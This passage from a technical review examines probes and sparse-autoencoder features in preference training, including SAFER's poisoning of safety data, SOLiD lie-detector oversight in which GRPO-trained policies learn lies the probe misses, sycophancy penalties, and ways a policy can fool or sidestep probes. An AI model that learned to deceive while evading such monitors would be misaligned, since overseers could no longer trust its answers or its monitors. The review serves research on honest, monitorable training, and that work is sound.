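where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activation over all chosen and all rejected responses, and the constant C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 300 and 100 and a C of 100, s is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety. The 32 features with the top rating gave every training pair a safety score.

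Shi and colleagues used these scores both to deliberately damage the data and to clean it. They report that altering a small share of the pairs substantially lowered the reward model's safety accuracy while barely affecting its accuracy on ordinary chat. A developer who tested only general quality could therefore miss this kind of tampering. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety accuracy, but the original models already scored 92.3% and 94.9%, so there was little room for improvement.

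### Reward models built from features

*SAFER* adds a sparse autoencoder to a finished reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* puts one inside. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call the design SARM. They train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers and compute the reward as

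r(x, y) = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i on the response's last token and wᵢ is its learned weight. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 80,000 pairs. Afterwards, GPT-4o names the features from texts that activate them. A feature named "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877, so an activation of 100 would lower the score by about 0.09. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, there are 65,536 features and up to 192 are active at once, so even a full breakdown of one score is long.

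The largest version, SARM-4B, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model. Over two thirds of that lead comes from one of the benchmark's six parts, which uses questions with several equally good answers. On the other five, SARM-4B leads by an average of 0.7 points. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the ordinary reward models in the comparison, but those had at least 7.5 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard. To measure the autoencoder's effect on the score, they would need an ordinary reward model trained on the same base model and data.

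Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one of the same size reduced the score to 68.4. The trained features help, but a reward model can do fairly well without them. One reason may be that the layers below the autoencoder continue to change during reward training, so they can adapt to whatever features they feed. Because these layers change, a feature's meaning may also change during training, although naming the features afterwards reduces that problem.

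*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network of about 132,000 parameters on top of it. The method selects 128 features that are active more often on chosen responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the network receives the inner product of the response's activations with each of the 256 directions. The table compares the accuracy of this input with that of alternatives on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

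| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Directions of the selected features | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| All activations at that layer | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

SparseRM was more accurate than most conventional reward models trained on the same small datasets. But using the full activations worked at least as well, and using random directions came within three points, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding meaningful features. SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM, because its network combines inputs nonlinearly. In addition, an inner product can be large when the feature is inactive, so the feature's name may not describe what the network received.

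Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better to new responses. They used each reward model to filter pairs for DPO, then measured how often the trained policy ranked held-out safety pairs correctly. Accuracy was 79.9% with SparseRM and 78.7% with either an ordinary reward model or the full activations. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is about the size of SparseRM's lead. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own writing.

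### Style features under SimPO

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what preference training changes inside a policy by allowing only changes they could interpret. They froze two Gemma 2 models and added an adapter, a small network that strengthens or weakens sparse autoencoder features at a single layer. The adapter was trained on UltraFeedback pairs with the SimPO loss and a penalty for changing many features. A language model sorted the features into categories using their text descriptions. The table gives each category's share of the active features, with the later shares calculated from the published changes.

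| Features | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and formatting | 19.4% | 49.5% | 11.7% | 41.7% |
| Honesty, safety and ethics | 22.8% | 12.9% | 19.2% | 8.8% |

A feature can be active without affecting the result, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's changes to each category of features. In the 2B model, training had lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Removing the style changes raised it to 5.12, while removing the changes to honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. In the 9B model, training had lowered the loss from 6.09 to 2.46. Removing the style changes raised it to 3.21, and removing the changes to honesty, safety and ethics raised it to 2.67. Removing both sets in the 9B model raised the loss to 4.10, well above the 3.42 expected if the two increases simply added together. The categories therefore partly substitute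 for each other, and a single feature's contribution depends on what else is switched off.

This is good evidence that the adapter lowered the loss largely through style. It fits the strong preference for formatting that Movva and colleagues found in several datasets, and the bold section titles that appeared after OLMo 2's DPO training. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose slightly, from 55.8 to 56.1 for the 2B model and from 61.0 to 62.1 for the 9B one, so the result doesn't show that preference training makes models less honest.

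Ordinary SimPO training may also work differently from the adapter. The 9B model's GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero with the adapter, whereas a published version of the model with full SimPO training scored 77.8%. The adapter reached a slightly lower preference loss than full training, but evidently did so in a different way.

### Checking the names and the causes

A feature's name comes from a language model that has read a few examples. In a test of 500 features from *SAFER*, GPT-4o and people gave the same rating of safety relevance more than 80% of the time. This shows that they read the examples in the same way, but the examples may not represent everything that activates the feature. For example, GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature in *SAFER* as content that engages in or promotes harm, but under the scoring formula, its published score of +0.59 means that it is more active in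 the safer responses. Unless the sign is a misprint, the feature may respond to refusals that mention the harm.

Movva and colleagues test each feature description on new pairs and keep it if it correlates significantly with the feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, so a description can pass while explaining only 3% of the feature's variation. Comparing the features with annotators' own reasons is a more demanding test. At least one of the four active features matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

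In SARM, a feature affects the score by construction, so changing its weight must change the scores of responses that activate it. When Zhang and colleagues increased the influence of one safety feature, safe responses to safety prompts scored higher and other scores changed little. This confirms where the feature is active but doesn't identify what in the text activates it. Changing the text would test that more directly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports a limited attempt at this, in which researchers found the features that most affected a 7-billion-parameter preference model's score and used them to write a "jailbreak" response by hand.

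Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that features that separate high-reward from low-reward solutions don't necessarily detect good reasoning. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a Llama model's activations on 1,000 solutions of each kind from GRPO training. A subset of the features separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the researchers had chosen that subset because it separated these same solutions. With all the features, the groups overlapped almost completely, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate them either.

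The groups also differed in simpler ways. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. On held-out solutions, a classifier given only the words reached an AUC of 0.75, and one given only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete. That may be too strong, since the 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way, and removing the answer and structure cues from the text barely affected the word-based classifier. Still, if words alone can separate the groups, a feature's ability to separate them is not evidence that it detects reasoning.

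The same doubt applies to SARM. One of its positively weighted features is labelled "calculations and programming", but two of the three published examples end with a boxed answer. The feature might reward technical content or the appearance of a finished solution. Adding a boxed answer to an unfinished solution, and removing one from a correct solution, would help distinguish between these explanations.

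## Probes used to label preference data

Suppose a feature that is meant to detect good reasoning detects finished solutions instead. Researchers who use it only to inspect preference data will draw a wrong conclusion, but if it also helps decide which response is labelled as chosen, its mistakes enter the labels and then the policy. Developers might accept that risk because a probe can supply information that a cheap labeller lacks. A labeller who sees only the text may prefer a plausible lie to an awkward truth, but the model's activations may differ between the two responses even when the labeller can't tell which is true.

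### How SOLiD assigns labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a method called SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors). They assume that cheap labellers prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, while trusted labellers prefer the truth but cost much more. SOLiD uses a probe to select which responses the trusted labellers see.

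DolusChat, a dataset built for the experiments, contains 65,000 conversations written by commercial language models. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer, defined as one that the facts directly contradict. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

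Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the probe, 5% for the final evaluation and the remaining 58,500 for preference training. The probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's middle-layer activations at the end of the response. It reached an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.903 for a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions relate to deception. Depending on the threshold for flagging a response, the probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% or about 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%.

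No people labelled the pairs. A formula took their place, with a reward of 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a flagged lie, which a trusted labeller would have recognised. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that the lie becomes the chosen response:

unflagged lie against truth: σ(2 − 1) = 0.73

flagged lie against truth: σ(−1 − 1) = 0.12

The paper gives 5% instead of 12% for a flagged lie. The figure may come from comparing the wrong pair, because a reward gap of 3, the gap between a flagged and an unflagged lie, would give 5%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

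If the probe's true positive rate is t, the lie is the preferred response in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61t of all pairs. This fraction falls below half when t exceeds 0.38, so a policy that couldn't tell flagged lies from unflagged ones would then learn to prefer the truth. But unflagged lies still earn the highest reward whenever t is below 1. SOLiD makes them rarer in the data without removing the incentive to produce them.

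### DPO and GRPO with the same labels

Cundy and Gleave trained one set of policies with DPO on the labelled pairs and another with GRPO against a reward model fitted to those pairs. GPT-4o classified the policies' answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human judgments on 91% of responses. The table shows three policies for which the paper gives exact rates, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column comes from the formula above.

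| Algorithm | Probe's TPR | Pairs in which the lie wins | Lies among the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

The last policy gave deceptive answers almost every time, even though its training labels favoured the truthful answer in most pairs. Across all the runs, GRPO policies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time once the TPR fell below about 75%. Elsewhere the paper puts this threshold at about 70% or 60%, so the exact value is uncertain. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so DPO's worst results were close to the original rate.

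A strong KL penalty also kept models trained with GRPO honest. With a detector TPR of about 68%, the deception rate fell as the penalty's coefficient β rose, and at β below 0.05 about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. With a TPR of about 91%, β mattered much less. The penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, because it keeps the trained model close to the reference.

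Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. GRPO samples eight responses to each question, and the reward model's scores show directly which do best, so GRPO can find unflagged lies. DPO has a single stored pair for each question, which makes it hard to learn what separates unflagged lies from flagged ones. It mostly learns the average preference, which favours the truth at these TPRs.

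This account fits the gradual rise under DPO but doesn't fully explain why GRPO changes so abruptly. In runs with a different reward model, lowering the TPR from 88% to 70% raised the share of unflagged lies that the reward model recognised from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the first change can explain the second. It might, because under the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of a response depends exponentially on its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model lies 22% of the time and β is 0.1, the value in the main experiments. If the lies available to the policy score 0.3 points below the truth, the optimal policy lies 1.4% of the time, and if they score 0.3 points above it, 85% of the time. A small improvement in how well the reward model recognises unflagged lies could be enough to move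 their score from below the truth's to above it.

The reward model in those runs had learnt from the true rewards instead of the noisy pairwise labels. It reproduced the labelling rule more accurately, and GRPO then needed a TPR of about 75% instead of 60% to keep the policy honest. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a better reward model reduced overoptimisation, but their labels were correct. When the labels systematically favour some lies, a reward model that fits them more closely makes the policy less honest.

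### How far the comparison goes

Both algorithms began with the same labelled pairs, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the whole difference to the algorithms. That is fair for the complete training recipes, but they differed in more than fresh sampling. The DPO runs added a supervised loss on the chosen responses and smoothed the labels, both of which restrain the policy. GRPO had a bonus for varied output, which encourages exploration. Cundy and Gleave also don't compare the policies at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training. Running online DPO with the same reward model would show how much of GRPO's deception comes from sampling alone.

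DPO's deception rate also stayed below 10% at every value of β tested, which Cundy and Gleave take as further evidence that DPO doesn't need a strong penalty. But they varied β for DPO only at a TPR of about 90%, where GRPO hardly needed one either. They also barely tested TPRs below 38%, where the average label would favour the lie and DPO, which tends to learn the average, would start to encourage deception.

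They advise developers to use a probe with a TPR above 90%, an off-policy algorithm and strong regularisation towards an honest model, and to keep other monitors out of training so they can serve as a check. The drawback of an off-policy algorithm is that training on fresh samples produced better responses in most of the controlled comparisons. DolusChat can't be used to measure this drawback because its responses differ in honesty and aren't rated for usefulness.

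### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. They used CISPO instead of GRPO and ran no DPO comparison, so the evidence that DPO is safer still comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. They adjusted the KL coefficient during training to keep each model's divergence from its reference model near 0.15. With a fixed coefficient, the divergence would have differed between model sizes.

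The main measure is the share of all responses that are both deceptive and missed by a detector with a fixed threshold. When the probe used for labelling had a true positive rate (TPR) of 99%, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend with model size was robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% and above. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% and absent at 70% and below.

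Better probes can explain only part of the trend, since even the smallest models' probes had an AUC above 0.98. Larger reward models worked against the trend, because at TPRs of 80% or less they were more likely to score an undetected lie above an honest answer. But larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which seems to have compensated. In a regression, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for lies did. The trend may therefore be due as much to the honesty of large instruction-tuned models as to SOLiD, and it might not appear in a model family whose larger models don't start out more honest.

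A rate of 14% still means one undetected lie in every seven responses. GPT-4o was again the judge and this time agreed with people on 86% of responses, so its error rate is about as large as the rate it measured. The comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the rate measured at any one size, although the largest model had only one run.

The facts that expose each lie appear in the conversation, so an AI judge could find the lie by reading the text, without access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such monitors to outperform probes on DolusChat. Probes would be most useful where the text doesn't reveal the lie, but neither study tested that. In both studies, every pair also contrasts a truthful response with a deceptive one, whereas most pairs in an ordinary preference dataset would not.

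### Trusted labels and false positives

SOLiD is meant to save expensive labels. If a share f of the responses are lies and training the probe requires n of them, the number of trusted labels for N responses is

n/f + N · [TPR · f + FPR · (1 − f)]

In rounded figures, the main experiment had 120,000 responses, half of them lies. With 3,000 lies used to train the probe, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the number of responses checked comes to 54,600, or 46% of the total. Checking that many at random would also have made lying unprofitable, because a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.64 on average, compared with 1 for the truth.

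The probe has an advantage over random checks when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of responses are lies and a probe trained on 300 of them has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. SOLiD then uses 18,000 trusted labels, and the average reward for a lie is −0.4. With 18,000 random checks the average would be 1.55, so the policy would be rewarded for lying. Cundy and Gleave report −0.29 and 1.475 for the two random-check averages, which don't follow from their formula, but the conclusions are the same. The calculation assumes that the policy doesn't learn to produce the lies that the probe misses.

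It also assumes a low false positive rate, which is hard to guarantee when the probe's training data differ from the data it labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. The table gives the false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%. In a set of 1,000 responses that includes 50 lies, each probe would catch 45 of the lies, and the last column shows how many honest responses it would also flag.

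| Model | Probe's training data | False positive rate | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 3 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 35 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 133 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 18 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 409–637 |

Policies trained with the transferred probes were about as honest as those trained with the original probe, because a trusted labeller corrects each false alarm. But the false alarms give labellers more to review. In the worst Qwen case, they would review more than two thirds of all responses to find 45 lies.

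Changing which model wrote the responses can have a similar effect. When a probe trained on text from commercial models was applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates. Training the probe on the Llama model's own responses mostly fixed this. A developer who wants the benefits of on-policy preference data therefore also needs reliably labelled examples of the policy's own lies.

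### SOLiD-Defer

SOLiD-Defer does not use trusted labellers for preference labelling. Every response the probe flags gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie, so only the probe's training data needs expensive labels. In the main experiment this would save 48,600 labels.

The drawback is that false positives now corrupt the preference data. If the probe flags a truthful response and misses the lie paired with it, the lie is preferred with probability σ(3), or about 95%. If it flags both, each is equally likely to be preferred.

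In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary GRPO runs, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest policies at TPRs of 80% to 90%. Deception rose again above 90%, where false positives become common, and one policy trained at 95% lied much more than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this reversal. With either version of SOLiD, their Llama policies had undetected deception rates of roughly 10% to 20% at TPRs of 90% and above. Results at lower TPRs were noisier.

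According to the summary of their work, a high false positive rate could break this parity, but that didn't happen in the one test that came close to such conditions. With a probe trained on MASK, the false positive rate for the 8-billion-parameter model reached about 50% at a true positive rate of 99%, and SOLiD-Defer still did no worse than the standard method. If the probe's errors on the two responses in a pair are independent, these rates raise the share of pairs in which the lie is preferred from 13% to 31%, so the average label still favours the truth, which may explain the result. Errors concentrated on one kind of honest answer would be more harmful, because the policy would learn to avoid such answers.

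### Probes as the only labeller

SOLiD-Defer still relies on a cheap labeller for unflagged responses. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use a probe to choose both responses in every pair. They trained the probe on 500 responses from Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, using toxicity labels from a text classifier. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used the reply with the lowest probe score as the chosen response and the one with the highest as the rejected response, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a baseline run, they ranked the replies with the text classifier instead.

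| Labels from | Toxic replies after DPO | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The text classifier that labelled one run's preference data also measured toxicity at the end, which favours that run. With 100 test prompts and one seed, a gap of three points could easily be noise, and even the fall from 23% to 14% is less than two standard errors if the samples are independent.

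The last column shows how well probes could detect toxicity after training, since training on a probe's labels might make it harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on each finished model's activations, and these worked better after probe-labelled DPO than after classifier-labelled DPO. They suggest that the model keeps the features the probe uses because they help it separate the probe's chosen and rejected responses. This result is encouraging, but if the AUCs come from the same 100 prompts, each depends on only 11 to 15 toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz also note that toxicity is easy to recognise from the text, and that they can't tell whether training removed the toxic tendency or only its expression.

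An informal forum report from 2026 describes using DPO to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs selected with two probes. The original probes showed no change during training, while the AUC of new probes rose from 0.47 to 0.53. Both values are close to chance, so this is very weak evidence that the model learnt anything the original probes couldn't detect.

A probe can also use a small number of human labels to label a much larger dataset. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) proposes a method for communities whose preferences AI judges don't reflect and who can't label tens of thousands of pairs themselves. The method trains a probe on up to 500 labelled pairs, uses it to label about 50,000 more, and runs DPO or a related method on the result. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which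 each labeller matched the original labels. All the labellers are based on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked directly | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on 500 pairs | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Probe trained on 500 pairs | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |

The small model's activations evidently contain information about preferences that direct prompting can't elicit. Prompting a larger model elicits more of it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted directly, matched 89.9% of the labels on Nectar and 71.2% on UltraFeedback, though it did no better than chance on HH-RLHF.

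Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the probe is close to the ceiling on HH-RLHF because human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. However, as with InstructGPT's contractors, the ceiling is higher than the agreement rate. If the annotators err independently, a perfect labeller would match the recorded labels about 76% of the time.

Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that, if the errors were random, 50,000 probe labels with an accuracy of 57.7% would carry roughly as much information as 1,200 correct ones. The equivalent is about 2,900 at 62.1% accuracy and about 12,800 at 75.3%. All three exceed 500, which fits Galatolo and Beloucif's finding that training on probe-labelled data beat training on the 500 original labels alone. They also report that it remained competitive, in most settings, with training on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. This is less surprising if gains grow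 as slowly with the number of comparisons as Aouad and colleagues propose, since 50,000 correct labels would achieve only about a quarter more than 1,200.

The evidence that probe labels can help serve neglected communities is weaker. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many countries, chosen and rejected responses produced distinct average activations in a pretrained Llama model, but the difference shrank or vanished in the aligned version. This is a reason to distrust aligned models as judges for such groups. But the training experiments used HH-RLHF, Nectar and UltraFeedback, which represent mainstream preferences, and an aligned Qwen model judged which policy was better. Showing that a policy had adapted to a particular community would require members of that community to judge its responses.

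## Probes used as the reward

Developers can use a probe to label stored preference pairs before policy training starts, or run it during training and use its score for each new response as the reward. The most developed example targets hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. An AI judge can check claims by searching the web, but a training run produces so many that checking them this way becomes very expensive.

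### How *Features as Rewards* works

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. They work at Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools.

The probes were trained on judgements from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini extracted nearly 5 million claims from these answers and checked each one twice with web search. It labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of its corrections and retractions.

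Reinforcement learning uses four probes trained on these labels:

1. The first probe reads the activations for each token of an answer and marks the factual claims.
2. The second estimates the probability that a marked claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, the policy considers the claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
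4. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma model as it processes the policy's text.
5. The CISPO algorithm makes high-scoring passages more probable.

In one published example, the policy wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven, which is right. A retraction would have withdrawn the claim without giving a new number.

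The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so a garbled passage gets a low reward even if the probe scores it too highly. Retracting is easier than correcting. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions were valid, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Prasad and colleagues added a term that steers the policy towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions to stop it from retracting everything.

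Both scoring probes had an AUC of 0.88, so they sometimes overrate a passage. In one example, a correction that failed to fix the error still scored 0.785. A policy could learn to exploit such mistakes.

### What the 58% consists of

On 999 held-out prompts, with Gemini as the judge, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model.

| Source of the reduction | Points | What it needs at run time |
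|---|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 | Only the trained policy |
| Corrections and retractions in the text improve what follows | 35 | The monitoring probes and inserted passages |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the false claims themselves | 13 | The monitoring probes, with 32 candidate passages per claim |

A developer who deploys the trained policy without the probes gets only the 10-point reduction. Training rewarded only the corrections and retractions, so even this reduction goes beyond what was rewarded. The policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims.

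The largest part comes from inserting each correction or retraction while the policy is still writing the answer. Later sentences then don't build on the false claim, and the inserted passages may make the policy more cautious in general. Answers with insertions averaged 59.1 claims, about 7% fewer than before. If the missing claims would have been false as often as the others, their absence explains six or seven of the 35 points.

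The original Gemma model, with the same monitoring probes and inserted passages but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%, more than half of the headline figure. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the project, attributes 24.9 points of this to the effect on later text. Training and best-of-32 sampling together added about 27 points, most of it from training.

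The 13 points of direct reduction include retractions, which mark a claim as unreliable without giving the correct information. The monitoring probes flagged 56% of the policy's false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, validly retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the trained policy with insertions makes about 55. The probes flag 31 of these, and the policy corrects 7 and retracts 11. These 18 fixes exceed the 13-point reduction, presumably because the inserted passages also introduce some errors. About 15% of the flagged claims were not false.

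The full system also uses extra compute each time it answers a question. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 passages, a majority vote decides whether to correct or retract the claim, and the system keeps the highest-scoring passage of the winning kind. This comes to roughly 170 short passages per answer if the test answers contained as many false claims as the training answers, which had about 15 each before training.

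### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's shorter account gives a lower figure, roughly $2,500, for all 360 steps. The $3,818 doesn't include the cost of labelling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims. The saving is therefore largest for a developer who uses the same probes in several runs, or for monitoring as well as training.

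Asking Gemma to judge its own work would also take little compute, but when the system chose the best of 256 candidate passages by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10, its success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when it chose by the probes' scores. Prasad and colleagues infer that Gemma's activations contain information that prompting can't elicit. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the probes had learnt from hundreds of thousands of graded examples and the prompted model had learnt from none. Comparing the probes with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades would be fairer.

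The average score on ten standard benchmarks stayed at 63.4. Nine of the scores changed by at most one point, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. Goodfire's claim of no degradation is therefore too strong, and a loss of factual knowledge would be a problem for a method meant to make answers more factual.

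In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of ordinary answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so general answer quality seems to have stayed the same. A rarer problem was that repeated or severe inserted corrections sometimes pushed the model so far from familiar text that the rest of the answer degenerated.

### Probe rewards without training

A probe score can also help choose among finished responses without changing the policy's weights. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and lowered the reward of responses it flagged. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 1.6 and a probe score of 0.9, while a candid one has a reward of 1.0 and a probe score of 0.1. Subtracting the probe score leaves 0.7 for the flattering answer and 0.9 for the candid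 one, so the candid answer is chosen.

Papadatos and Freedman optimised the corrected reward with best-of-n sampling and found less sycophancy in several open models. This result is good evidence that reward models contain a usable signal of sycophancy. However, it is a mild test of the penalty's robustness, because best-of-n sampling stays close to the original policy, with a KL divergence of 2.5 for n = 32. A policy trained on the corrected reward might learn forms of flattery that the probe misses.

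Even mild selection on an internal signal can fail if the signal correlates with success but doesn't cause it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features as a reward for Octo-Base, a robot control model, in a simulator. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then sampled several action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature reward.

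The reward rose well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. Choosing at random, or by random features, also gave one success in four. Octo-Base succeeded in all four with its normal procedure, and in three of four with the researchers' own sampling code. With so few episodes, the difference between three successes and one could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the feature reward did harm. But such a reward can rise a lot with no visible benefit. This could happen if, for example, a feature is active whenever the gripper is near an object, which is the case in most successful attempts but also in many failed ones.

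### A probe's gradient and a probe's score

One way developers can train on a probe is to add its output to the loss and let the gradient pass through the probe into the policy's activations. For a linear probe with weights w applied to activations h, the added term is λ(w·h), where λ sets its strength. Lowering this term reduces the activations' component along w, whether or not the policy's behaviour changes.

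A network can produce the same outputs with many different internal representations. In a simplified network, one could rotate the activations wherever a layer writes them and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads them. The outputs would stay the same, but a fixed probe would now measure the wrong direction. Training that backpropagates through the probe can find such changes directly.

In the other approach, reinforcement learning uses the probe's score as an ordinary numerical reward. If the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the model, as in Prasad and colleagues' training runs, the copy and the probe together form a reward model that always gives the same text the same score. The policy therefore can't raise its reward by changing its activations alone.

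| How the probe is used | What the update targets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through a probe on the policy | The policy's activations | The activations change and the behaviour doesn't |
| Score as reward, probe on the policy | The probability of responses | Overrated text, and activations that drift during training |
| Score as reward, probe on a frozen copy | The probability of responses | Overrated text |
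| Best-of-n selection | Nothing | Overrated text, limited by the number of samples |

Freezing the copy doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The policy can still learn to fool the probe, and how often it does so depends on how much extra reward this brings. Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the reference model fools the probe, and β is 0.1. Such responses make up 75% of the optimal policy's output if their reward is 0.8 higher than that of other responses, but less than 0.2% if it is only 0.05 higher.

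The hallucination project may have gone well partly because a policy that doesn't know the right fact can still retract its claim. Good retractions score highly (0.988 in one published example), so fooling the probe brings little extra reward. In SOLiD, by contrast, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer. The target of 60% corrections may weaken this protection, because it pushes the policy to offer corrections even where retracting would be better.

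Prasad and colleagues tested whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 passages, applying them to activations from either the frozen model or the policy, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. A developer therefore needn't keep a second model in memory at run time. The result comes from one seed, and it is what one would expect when the reward gives the policy no incentive to change its activations.

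The transfer test doesn't show whether the policy had learnt to write text that the probes overrate, but Gemini's grades give better evidence. The share of passages that Gemini graded as successful rose during training, and the share of successful corrections was still rising at step 360. If the policy had mainly been learning to exploit the probes' errors, those shares should have stalled or fallen. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, so the grades would miss any mistakes that Gemini and the probes shared. Prasad and colleagues could catch those only in their manual audits. They accept that further optimisation could change the result.

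### The dispute over training on interpretability

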